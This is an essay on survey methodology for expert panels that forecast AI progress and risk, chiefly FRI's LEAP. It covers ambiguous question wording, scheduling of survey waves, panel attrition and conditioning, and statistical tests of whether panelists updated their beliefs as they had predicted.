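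A question can be asked again even if it never resolves. In the first wave, FRI told panelists that it would never resolve the question about AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale, which it called "inherently subjective", and instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations. Repeating the question can show whether opinions have changed, but the forecasts can never be scored.

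### A vote share reported as a probability

The first wave also described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no human freelancer can outperform it, and it can write a novel of prize-winning quality. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in a December 2030 survey.

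The average expert gave 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these numbers as the chances of each scenario, but the panelists had forecast how a vote would split.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it and vote "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% to vote that way. Her expected share of "rapid" votes is therefore 0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 10% = 25%. Ben thinks rapid progress is impossible but that a quarter of the panel are enthusiasts who will vote "rapid" whatever happens, so he also answers 25%.

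Even with the same beliefs, Ana's best answer depends on how FRI scores it. LEAP scores single estimates by squared error, so her best answer is the average, 25%. Under absolute error it would be the median, which is 10% because she sees an 80% chance that the vote will be 10%.

To recover a probability from a vote share, a reader needs two numbers that FRI did not ask for:

| Expected "rapid" vote if progress is rapid | Expected "rapid" vote if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
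|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 10% | 17% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Only the first row, in which the panel never errs, gives the figure that FRI published.

Readers on a public forum noticed the problem within days of the report's release in November 2025. One pointed out that someone 51% sure of a given vote share and someone 99% sure of it would give the same number. By 2 December, FRI had changed its text to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

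The correction made the sentence match the question, but it couldn't change how panelists had read the question. One superforecaster on the panel said he had answered as if FRI had asked for the probability of each scenario. If FRI's own researchers confused vote shares with probabilities, other panelists probably did too, and the 23% then mixes the two in unknown proportions.

FRI worded the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a direct forecast can't be scored without an agreed outcome. The panel could ask two questions instead. Each panelist would first give their own probability for each scenario, which FRI would study but not score, and then forecast the vote, which FRI could score. The old wording should run alongside the new for one wave, because replacing it outright would make new answers hard to compare with earlier ones.

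A second complaint about the same question is harder to fix. Critics thought that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher, and FRI offered nothing slower. The researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer. They also reported that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Panelists who disagree this much about the present will also picture different futures. The problem carries over to Wave 9, which asked for forecasts of catastrophe conditional on the slow and rapid scenarios.

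### Letting the panel decide

In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

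The median expert gave an 80% chance that there will ever be a yes vote. If there is one, the median expert put the chance that it comes by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of a yes vote, with a median year of 2047 if it happens. These years are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that there is never a yes vote. Taking the experts' medians as one person's view, the chance of a yes vote by 2050 is about 40% (0.80 × 0.50).

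One reason to resolve a question by vote is that no statistical office compares software with the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. Another is that a group's judgment is usually better than one member's. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work in which combined expert estimates of this kind were accurate, although accuracy can be tested only where the true answer eventually becomes known. A vote also allows a stubborn panelist to contribute, since someone who will call any future "rapid" can still honestly forecast what everyone else will call it, and FRI can reward them for getting it right.

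Resolving a question by the panel's own vote is a problem for a study of changes of mind, because the opinions being tracked also decide the outcome. If a majority declares in 2035 that AGI exists, and the same people's risk estimates rise in the same wave, this would not show that the arrival of AGI made them more worried, since one change of mood could have moved both the vote and the estimates.

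The outcome can also change because experts leave the panel, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 144 of 300 experts think AGI exists and 15 of the other 156 leave, those 144 become a majority of the remaining 285.

FRI anticipated this for the 2030 scenario vote. It told panelists that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists, and promised to recruit a panel with that make-up if the membership changed significantly. Among the experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. This difference may already be large enough to require FRI to recruit a panel for the 2030 vote, depending on what "significantly" means.

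Outsiders can judge how a question resolves. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" that would use its own judgment to settle questions with no other source. FRI uses a similar arrangement in LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, where five mathematicians from the relevant field would vote on whether the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without the AI. A council costs money and its members have opinions too, but the study isn't measuring their opinions.

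Where a council is impractical, FRI could randomly assign half the panel to forecast the vote and the other half to cast it. It could also ask every panelist in each wave whether AGI exists *now* by the stated definition. That would record who changed their mind and when. It would also fix another gap in the question, since a majority can only be shown to agree in a year when somebody asks them.

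Anyone who repeats the AGI question needs the text that panelists saw rather than a summary of it. A footnote to FRI's summary of Wave 8 describes AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. It doesn't mention cost, and "top" is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile.

### The event that almost counts

Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026) included a question about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

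Two days after the survey closed, the U.S. government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days before the order, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). FRI ruled that the order did not count because it came after the models' release. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

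Before that withdrawal, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called it the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and customers needed government clearance to get access, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The limits were gone by 8 July. A White House official then told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had not given OpenAI any "green light", because companies don't need its permission.

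| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limits on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After release | Before release |
| Legal force | Government order | Request, which OpenAI accepted |
| Lasted until | 30 June 2026 | Early July 2026 |
| Obstacle to a yes on LEAP's question | The models were already out | The government may not have "restricted" anything |

Within a month, the U.S. government had forced one company to withdraw released models and persuaded another to hold back a model. FRI said it would watch whether events around GPT-5.6 met its criteria.

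Other wordings would have counted different events. The market *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasting questions, covers both released and unreleased models but only legal requirements. An order like the one Anthropic received would count if it applied to OpenAI, but a request would not. The phrase "on safety grounds" could also make a question hard to resolve, because Anthropic's order cited national security. The government never published the order, as Just Security notes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so whoever resolves a question about it has to rely on the company's account.

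An event like this can change a panelist's risk estimate before the question resolves. Nora, an invented panelist, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the chance that a government will restrict a release by 2028 at 25%. A yes would lower her risk estimate to 8%, so by the averaging rule a no would raise it to about 10.7%. The order on Anthropic's models has not resolved the question, which stays open until 2028, but it does show that the U.S. government is willing to act quickly. She might now raise the chance of a yes to 50%, and her risk estimate should then fall to about 9.3%.

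Whether she should go further depends on why a yes would have reassured her. If she had doubted that governments would ever stand up to AI companies, the order is most of the evidence she was waiting for, and she should be close to 8%. If she thinks a dangerous model has to be stopped before anyone can use it, an order that arrived three days late should reassure her much less. The organisers can't tell from her recorded forecast of 8% which reason she had.

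FRI was right to keep to its wording. Loosening criteria after the fact penalises the panelists who read them closely and teaches everyone else to guess how the organisers will rule. A better approach is to ask about several steps from the start, such as a formal request to delay a release, an order against a model already on sale, and an order that blocks a launch. Panelists would give a probability and a conditional risk forecast for each step. Where that takes too much survey time, the organisers can send a short follow-up after a near miss, asking panelists whether it changed their risk estimate and why.

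### Different events behind the same words

A commenter found two very different readings of "avoiding shutdown" in the 2023 replication question. An AI could meet the easier one by renting computers from several cloud companies, so that when one copy goes down the others start a new one. To meet the harder one, it would have to break into secure private computing clusters and run there undetected.

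Suppose two people agree that there is a 30% chance of the cloud version by 2030 and a 2% chance of the break-in version. If one takes the question to mean the cloud version and the other the break-in version, they will write 30% and 2%. They would then appear to disagree sharply about the crux, so the organisers would pick it as a good way to bring the two closer. Most of the gap between the two camps on this question is probably real, given how differently they saw AI in general, but some of it may arise because they read the question differently.

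Participants in the same study also estimated when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The commenter asked whether this would include a world where people choose to follow AI advisers who serve them well. Someone who thinks it would could give an early date without alarm, while someone else could give the same date and mean a disaster. The commenter also put the chance of extinction at perhaps a fifth of the chance of extremely bad outcomes. A panel that asked about "extinction" in one wave and "catastrophe" in the next would record a fivefold rise in such a person's worry, even if their views had not changed.

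FRI has found this problem in one of its own questions. LEAP's third wave asked what share of school hours American pupils would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues left the question out of their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways, which they note can happen even after extensive vetting. The written explanations that LEAP collects can help reveal such differences, but only after forecasters have answered. It's easier to check before launch by having a few outsiders each describe a news story that would settle the question. If their stories differ, the criteria need examples of what would and would not count.

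### A checklist before launch

- Save the exact text, background figures and answer format that panelists will see, and reuse them.
- Name the source, and decide what happens if it stops publishing, changes its method or corrects its mistakes.
- Ask for a probability if you plan to report one.
- If a vote settles the question, fix who votes and when, and ask panelists separately what they themselves believe.
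- Write down a few events that would almost count, and state which side of the line each one falls on.
- Ask panelists why a yes would change their risk estimate.
- Have people from outside the project explain in their own words what would produce a yes.

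## When to ask again, and keeping the same respondents

Even a perfectly worded question can't show why experts changed their answers if too much has happened since they last answered it. FRI first asked about AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale in the summer of 2025 and repeated the question in April and May 2026. In between, the testing organisation METR added measurements of ten new models, switched to a larger set of test tasks and corrected an error in its analysis, according to the log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. FRI also published the panel's first results in November 2025, so panelists could see how their colleagues had answered. Their estimates on the scale rose, and any of these events, or many others, could have been the reason.

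A short gap between rounds makes it much easier to find what changed a respondent's view. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent can complete with a stated reliability. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. On 14 January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. On 20 February METR added a model that scored about twelve. On 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and gave the new measurement as the reason, although she didn't take the twelve hours literally because the 95% interval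 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her two statements were seven weeks apart. If she had given her views only in January and October, nobody could tell which of the year's models had changed her mind.

### Four schedules

LEAP pays its experts about $3.80 per minute of survey time. If a risk question takes two minutes, asking all 339 experts costs about $2,600, compared with about $56,500 in expert fees for a full wave. The table uses these figures and assumes eight waves a year.

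| Schedule | Expert fees | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk question to everyone in every wave | $20,500 a year | Each person's changes, to within about six weeks | Panelists remember and repeat their last answer |
| Same question to a random quarter of the panel in each wave | $5,100 a year | Changes in the group's view, to within about six weeks | Each person answers only about twice a year |
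| Extra five-minute survey when a crux resolves | $6,400 each time | Changes within days of one event | The survey itself draws attention to the event |
| Changing topics, with the question repeated after nine months | $2,600 each time | How far each person has moved in total | No way to tell why |

LEAP has followed the pattern in the last row so far. This lets FRI cover many subjects in the same year, which matters to the policymakers LEAP is meant to serve, but it is a poor way to study how people change their minds about risk.

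Rotating the panel asks less of each expert but makes changes in their views harder to detect. Suppose panelists' risk estimates vary a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 2 in log odds, while each person's own estimate shifts much less between surveys, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If FRI asks one quarter of the experts in March and another quarter in April, the typical estimate would have to rise from 2% to about 3.6% before FRI could distinguish the change from chance differences between the two groups. If FRI asks all 339 both times and compares each person with themselves, it could detect a rise from 2% to 2.1%. FRI can avoid most of the loss from rotation by asking everyone once at the start and comparing each quarter with its own starting answers, which would let it detect a rise to about 2.3%.

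The extra survey needs more care than the others, because asking people "this has now happened, what do you think of the risk?" suggests that they ought to have reacted. FRI should write its list of triggers in advance and send the same short survey on one or two random dates when no question has resolved. If estimates rise just as much on those dates, the survey itself is causing the rise.

Changing the topic of each survey can also affect answers to a repeated question. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted Wave 9 to major risks from AI and planned the next wave around its benefits. A panelist who has just spent half an hour imagining cures for disease may give a lower probability of catastrophe than they would have a month earlier. An easy remedy is to put the repeated question first in every survey, before the questions on that month's topic.

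For a panel about risk, the arithmetic supports combining one full round at the start, a rotating quarter after that, and money set aside for two or three extra surveys.

### The result that arrived during Wave 8

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, the record was 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast.

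By accident, some panelists had answered before that Friday and others had not, so FRI could compare the two groups.

If horizons double every seven months, roughly the long-run pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April grows to about 3.4 hours in December, which matches the median expert's answer. Starting from 3.1 hours in May gives 6.7 hours by December, or nearly 12 if horizons double every four months, which is closer to the recent pace. Late respondents who knew the May figure and extended the trend should therefore have forecast horizons at least twice as long as early respondents did.

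For an even simpler check, FRI could compare the share of answers below 3.1 hours before and after 8 May. A record for the year cannot fall unless METR revises it, so from that date no informed panelist had a reason to expect less than 3.1 hours. If the share barely dropped, most late respondents hadn't heard the news.

Several things would spoil the comparison:

- People who leave a survey to the last weekend differ from people who answer in the first week. They may be busier, or work in the industry and know more. FRI could check whether the two groups also differed on questions that METR's figure has no bearing on, such as whether AI will harm relationships, and on questions from earlier waves.
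- The late group could be tiny. If a tenth of 300 experts answered in the last four days, that is 30 people.
- Some early respondents may have seen it coming. METR says a measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so a model's reputation can get around before its score does.
- Someone may open the survey on 6 May and finish it on 9 May. FRI needs the time of each answer, not just of the final submission.
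- Late respondents who read only the survey's own background text would have seen the old baseline of 1.5 hours, unless FRI updated it. If it did, early and late respondents answered different questions.

FRI could avoid the biggest of these problems by inviting a randomly chosen third of the panel each week. If news arrived in the middle of a wave, the people invited before and after it would then be random groups. FRI could also show the new figure to a random half of the people who haven't answered yet. Comparing the two halves would measure the effect of knowing the figure, with no need to guess who had heard of it.

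Even a perfect comparison here would have shown only how forecasts of METR's measure responded. FRI asked its catastrophe questions in Wave 9, which opened on 19 May, eleven days after METR's announcement, when the news was already available to everybody. If Wave 8 had also included one catastrophe question, the same accident of timing would have let FRI test whether a jump in AI ability changes estimates of danger.

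### Where METR's measure stands now

The measure has changed a lot since May. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR also added much longer tasks to its suite. No model met METR's standard on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

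The working week is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline number, so it doesn't settle the question LEAP asked. An 80% horizon that started at 3.1 hours in May and doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 11 hours by the date of the update. If this extrapolation is even roughly right, the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours was far too low, and AI had also passed the eight-hour mark, which the median expert expected in 2030.

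The measure behind the question keeps changing, which complicates asking it again. In January 2026 METR moved to a new task suite and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The horizons also depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with more realistic assumptions about these times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimate of 3.1 hours could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a panel that wants a forecast to mean the same thing next year would do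 better to ask how fast the horizon is doubling.

### How losing members can look like a change of view

Suppose 100 of 300 experts put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other 200 put it at 1%. The average is 7.3%. If half of the more worried group leaves the panel, the average falls by about a third, to 4.8%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Panels of every kind lose members, and most of the losses come early. *Annual Report on Trends in Panel Attrition in Understanding Society, 2026 Edition* (Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn, 2026) tracks attrition in a British household study that has recruited several samples since 2009. *Reducing Attrition in Phone-based Panel Surveys* (Alrababah, Casalis and colleagues, 2025) reports retention figures collected from panels in political science.

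| Panel | People at the start | Share answering later |
|---|---|---|
| British households, recruited 2009–11 | 43,673 | 78% at the second wave, 33% at the fifteenth |
| British households, recruited 2022–24 | 7,975 | 68% at the second wave |
| U.S. political panel, online | 2,635 | 72% after 9 months, 54% after 24 |
| German political panel, online | 3,435 | 58% after 9 months, 44% after 15 |
| Danish political panel, online | 2,902 | 62% after 11 months, 54% after 16 |
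| Brazilian political panel, face to face | 4,882 | 50% after 24 months, 32% after 54 |

The British figures are minimums because some of the missing respondents have died or emigrated. After heavy early losses, the study now loses only about one percentage point of its original 2009 sample with each wave.

LEAP seems to be doing well by this standard. In total, 399 experts and superforecasters answered at least one of its first three waves, so at most 399 answered Wave 1. Both Wave 1 and Wave 8 were answered by 264 people, so at least 66% of the first wave's respondents also responded nine months later. LEAP pays its respondents, which presumably helps.

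Some groups lose more respondents than others, though. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew answers from 57 of the 76 industry experts who took part in any of the first three waves (75%), compared with 60 of the 68 economists (88%). People in the AI industry may be the first to see evidence that a crux is about to resolve. Weighting can't recover the views of those who stopped answering, just as it can't recover the views of lab employees who never joined.

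Personality also affects who stays. *Demographic and Psychological Predictors of Panel Attrition* (Satherley, Milojev and colleagues, 2015) found that people in a New Zealand study of attitudes who scored high on conscientiousness and on honesty and humility were more likely to answer all of the first four waves. These traits predicted staying at least as well as the usual demographic variables. They also distinguished people who left for good from those who skipped a wave and came back. A panel should keep inviting people who miss a survey, because they may return.

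### How being surveyed can change the answers

Panel conditioning is harder to see because it affects the people who stay. The skeptic in FRI's 2023 study who raised a forecast tenfold during a call is a clear case, because no news had arrived. If FRI had recorded only the forecasts before and after the call, the rise would have looked like a response to events.

Repeated surveys can also produce the opposite error. Panelists who remember writing 2% may write it again to be consistent or save time, even though they are now more worried. Panelists who read the published results may drift toward the median, which would make the panel appear to be reaching agreement on the evidence.

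Comparing only matched respondents removes the error in the example of the 300 experts, since the 100 worried ones count only if they answered both times. It does not correct for conditioning, or for people leaving because their views changed. An expert who becomes alarmed, quits a job and starts campaigning may have no time for surveys. FRI can at least work out how much these departures could matter. If the 264 matched respondents in LEAP had raised their risk estimates by one percentage point on average, the other 135 would have to have lowered theirs by about two points for the average of all 399 to stay the same. Readers can judge whether that is plausible. Asking everyone who leaves for one last risk estimate would show more directly how their views had changed, at a cost of a few dollars each.

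To detect conditioning, a panel needs a comparison group that hasn't been through it, such as a refreshment sample of new members recruited by the original method and surveyed alongside the old ones. Suppose veterans first put the risk at 5% and now put it at 8%, while new recruits put it at 6%. One point of the rise probably reflects events in the world. The other two come either from being on the panel or from differences between the veterans who stayed and those who left. To tell which, organisers can check the first answers of the veterans who left. If those also averaged 5%, selective departure is a less likely explanation and conditioning a more likely one.

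Recruiting new experts in 2027 would bring another difficulty, because the field will have changed by then. The organisers could return to the original 2025 lists of names. Better still, a panel that is just starting can randomly choose some of the people who agree to join and hold them in reserve for a year. Those people would differ from the veterans only in not having answered the surveys. Surveying sixty experts from such a reserve would cost LEAP $10,000 in fees for one wave.

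A panel's reports should give the numbers needed to repeat whichever checks it uses. Alrababah and colleagues recommend reporting, for each wave, how many people the organisers contacted and how many answered, with separate attrition rates for original members and each refreshment sample. They also recommend reporting whether the organisers approached earlier dropouts again. FRI reports how many people matched between Wave 1 and Wave 8, which is a good start.

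### Measures that run between waves

Nobody records the panel's views in the weeks or months between waves. Prediction markets run continuously, so their prices can show the day an expectation changed. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a market on Manifold, covered nearly the same quantity as LEAP's question. A comment on the market reports an informal poll of METR staff, who on average gave a 29% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. If November's figure of a working week is a 50% horizon, the horizon has already passed 32 hours.

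Markets are a poor substitute for a panel on the ultimate question. As with FRI's accuracy prizes, nobody could collect winnings if humanity died out, so the price need not match what traders believe. Traders also change from day to day, so there are no matched respondents. Markets rarely offer the conditional forecasts needed for a crux, partly because the organisers must refund every bet if the condition never comes true, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

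In September 2026 FRI launched another kind of continuous series, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes. AIRO uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. AIRO reports the median of their forecasts for events that kill at least 10% of humanity.

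| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The questions were similar but not identical, and the answers came from different kinds of forecasters. Joining the two columns into one series would make the estimated risk by 2050 appear to triple over the summer.

AIRO also has a form of attrition, because stronger models replace weaker ones as they come out. The median can then move even though no model has changed its forecast. At launch the forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Suppose the two in the middle were 5.5% and 6.5%. If a new model at 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to 6.75%. FRI shows each model's forecasts separately, so readers can follow a single model over time, but only while its developer still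 offers it. In January, METR found that some of the older models it wanted to measure again were no longer publicly available.

A fixed model is in one respect a better panelist than a person, because it keeps no memory of its earlier answers unless someone supplies them, so asking it every day shouldn't condition it. This advantage disappears if the model searches the web and finds the dashboard. It also doesn't tire, so FRI can ask for far more forecasts than people would tolerate, including conditional ones. On 10 September the models expected the top score on the Epoch index to be 176 six months later. When each assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This is an expected update, and in March 2027 anyone can check whether the same models have moved that way.

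It is less clear how much weight these forecasts deserve. FRI found in July 2026 that a model had matched superforecasters on its benchmark, but the benchmark can only score questions that have resolved, so it can't yet score forecasts for 2050. Alexander reports that about a year ago FRI found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and that the experts he spoke to still thought models were worse than top superforecasters. Forecasts of AI progress are particularly weak. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which Alexander lists among their failures.

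For someone running an expert panel, AIRO is most useful for deciding when to ask again. If the models' forecasts jump in the week a crux resolves, that is a good time to send the panel a short extra survey. The survey is still needed because the forecasts can't show whether a particular economist who said in May that such an event would double her estimate has in fact doubled it.

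## Testing whether views moved as people said they would

Organisers need three forecasts to check whether the economist who said in May that an event would double her risk estimate moved as she expected: her forecast in May, the conditional forecast she gave for the answer that came true, and her forecast when the panel asks again. They convert all three to log odds, so that a doubling from 0.1% counts about as much as a doubling from 3%. Her expected update is the conditional forecast minus the original, and her realized update is the new forecast minus the original.

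For a whole panel, organisers can plot each matched respondent as a dot, with the expected update on the horizontal axis and the realized update on the vertical one, and fit a straight line:

realized update = intercept + slope × expected update

Here are five invented panelists after a crux resolved yes.

| Panelist | Before | Forecast if yes | After | Expected update | Realized update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
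| Dana | 20% | 35% | 30% | +0.77 | +0.54 |
| Felix | 10% | 18% | 14% | +0.68 | +0.38 |
| Hugo | 5% | 5% | 6% | 0 | +0.19 |
| Ines | 2% | 5% | 3% | +0.95 | +0.42 |
| Marta | 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | −0.70 | −0.23 |

The best-fit line has a slope of 0.42 and an intercept of 0.12. If people had moved exactly as they predicted, the slope would be 1 and the intercept 0. A slope of 0 would mean the people who expected a big change moved no more than those who expected none. The four who expected a change all moved in the direction they predicted, but only part of the way, from about a third of the expected distance for Marta to 70% for Dana.

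The intercept is the change in someone who expected no change. Here it would take a person from 5% to about 5.6%. Something other than the crux, such as other news in the same months, probably caused it. If a panel had a clearly positive intercept and a slope near zero, its members would have become more worried, but not in the way they had foreseen.

A slope of 0.42 can also arise if about two people in five update fully and the rest don't move, so organisers should look at the dots as well as the line. Five people are far too few to estimate the slope reliably, because real changes of mind vary widely. If the realized updates varied around the line with a standard deviation of 1, the slope's standard error would be 0.73, and the data would fit a true slope of 0 or of 1.

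### How noise alone can produce a slope

People don't give exactly the same number twice, even when their views haven't changed. Suppose two panelists both hold a steady view of 5%, both write that a yes would take them to 8%, and neither reacts when the yes arrives. In the first wave, one carelessly typed 3% and the other typed 8%. The first seems to have expected a rise of 5 points and risen by 2, and the second seems to have expected no change and fallen by 3. A line through their actual changes plotted against their expected changes has a slope of exactly 1, although neither responded to the crux.

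The cause is that the "before" forecast enters both variables. Write a, c and b for a person's true views before the crux resolves, on the supposition of the answer that came true, and afterwards, all in log odds. The survey records A = a + u, C = c + v and B = b + w, where u, v and w are independent errors with the same variance s². If nobody responded, b equals a, and

expected update = C − A = (c − a) + v − u

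realized update = B − A = w − u

The error u is in both lines, so the two updates rise and fall together. Writing d² for the variance across panelists of the true expected update c − a, the slope comes out at

s² / (d² + 2s²)

which is always positive. With d and s both at 0.5, it is 0.33.

Asking the baseline question twice removes this false slope. If the second answer is A′ = a + u′, organisers can use A to calculate the expected update and A′ to calculate the realized one. The realized update of someone who didn't respond is then w − u′, which shares no error with the expected update, so the slope is zero on average.

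| Slope when d = s = 0.5 | Nobody responded | Everyone responded as they had said |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline, used in both updates | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two separate baselines | 0 | 0.33 |

Even with a second baseline, noise in the expected updates flattens the line, so in the table a panel that updated exactly as it said it would has a slope of only 0.33. Organisers can correct this by also asking for the conditional forecast twice, then dividing the covariance of B − A′ and C − A by the covariance of C′ − A′ and C − A. In the example both covariances are 0.25, so the ratio is 1. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. At LEAP's rates, two extra numbers from all 339 experts would cost about $5,200.

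The false slope shrinks if people give the baseline and the conditional forecast together, because someone who has just typed 3% will probably adjust from 3%. Either way, panelists shouldn't see their old answers when they give the second baseline, because if they copy an answer, the two baselines will share its error. They should also give both baselines before news about the crux starts to arrive. Otherwise the second will already include part of their response to it.

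### What people can predict about their own reactions

Even if panel members are sincere, the slope may not be 1, because it is hard to imagine how evidence will affect you. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, tested this with two bags of blue and orange balls. A computer picked a bag at random and drew a ball from it, and participants, who knew the mix in each bag, gave the probability that the ball came from a particular bag. Some saw the ball before answering, while others answered in advance, either for both colors or for just one. Compared with seeing the ball first, answering in advance increased the average error by a third when participants answered for both colors and by more than half when they answered for one. The advance answers were noisier and tended to move too little.

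In 2023, FRI asked only for the risk after a yes, which resembles the one-color version of the experiment. Asking for the risk after a no as well should help, though perhaps not much. In the experiment, considering both colors removed the harm when a blue ball and an orange ball were equally informative, but had no effect when they weren't. Most cruxes are like the unequal case, because a surprising yes is usually more informative than an expected no.

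The closest precedent for the whole test is *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021). Shortly before large projects were due to report on repeats of published experiments, psychologists estimated how likely it was that the original effects were more than trivially small. A randomly chosen group also predicted how their confidence would change under six possible results, from a small effect in the wrong direction to a very large one in the right direction. Between a year and eighteen months later, participants read the real results and gave their confidence again. The final sample had 1,096 people.

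| Average confidence that the effect was real | Before | Predicted | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results that should lower confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Results that should raise confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved slightly further than they had predicted when the results were disappointing, and 12 points instead of the predicted 2 when the results were encouraging. In both cases they stopped well short of the Bayesian column, which shows where each person's starting belief should have led if they trusted the new data. So a panel could have a slope of 1 and still underreact, because the test measures only whether people know how they will react.

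McDiarmid's method also suits cruxes with a numerical answer. If a crux is the length of METR's longest time horizon, organisers can ask panellists to estimate the risk at four or five possible lengths, then interpolate between those estimates once the real figure is known.

The slope may also depend on the size of the update. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If panelists' conditional forecasts are sensible and their reactions follow this pattern, they will update more than they forecast when the expected update is small and less when it is large. A single straight line would hide this difference, so fitting small and large expected updates separately is worthwhile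 when there are enough people.

### Movements that are not changes of mind

Extreme answers often contain an error in the extreme direction, so the same person's next answer tends to be closer to the middle, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a panel's true views center on 2% with a standard deviation of 2 in log odds, and each answer contains an error with a standard deviation of 0.7. Without any news, the people who first answered 25% will average about 20% next time, and those who answered 0.1% will average about 0.14%, so the two camps will seem to have begun to agree.

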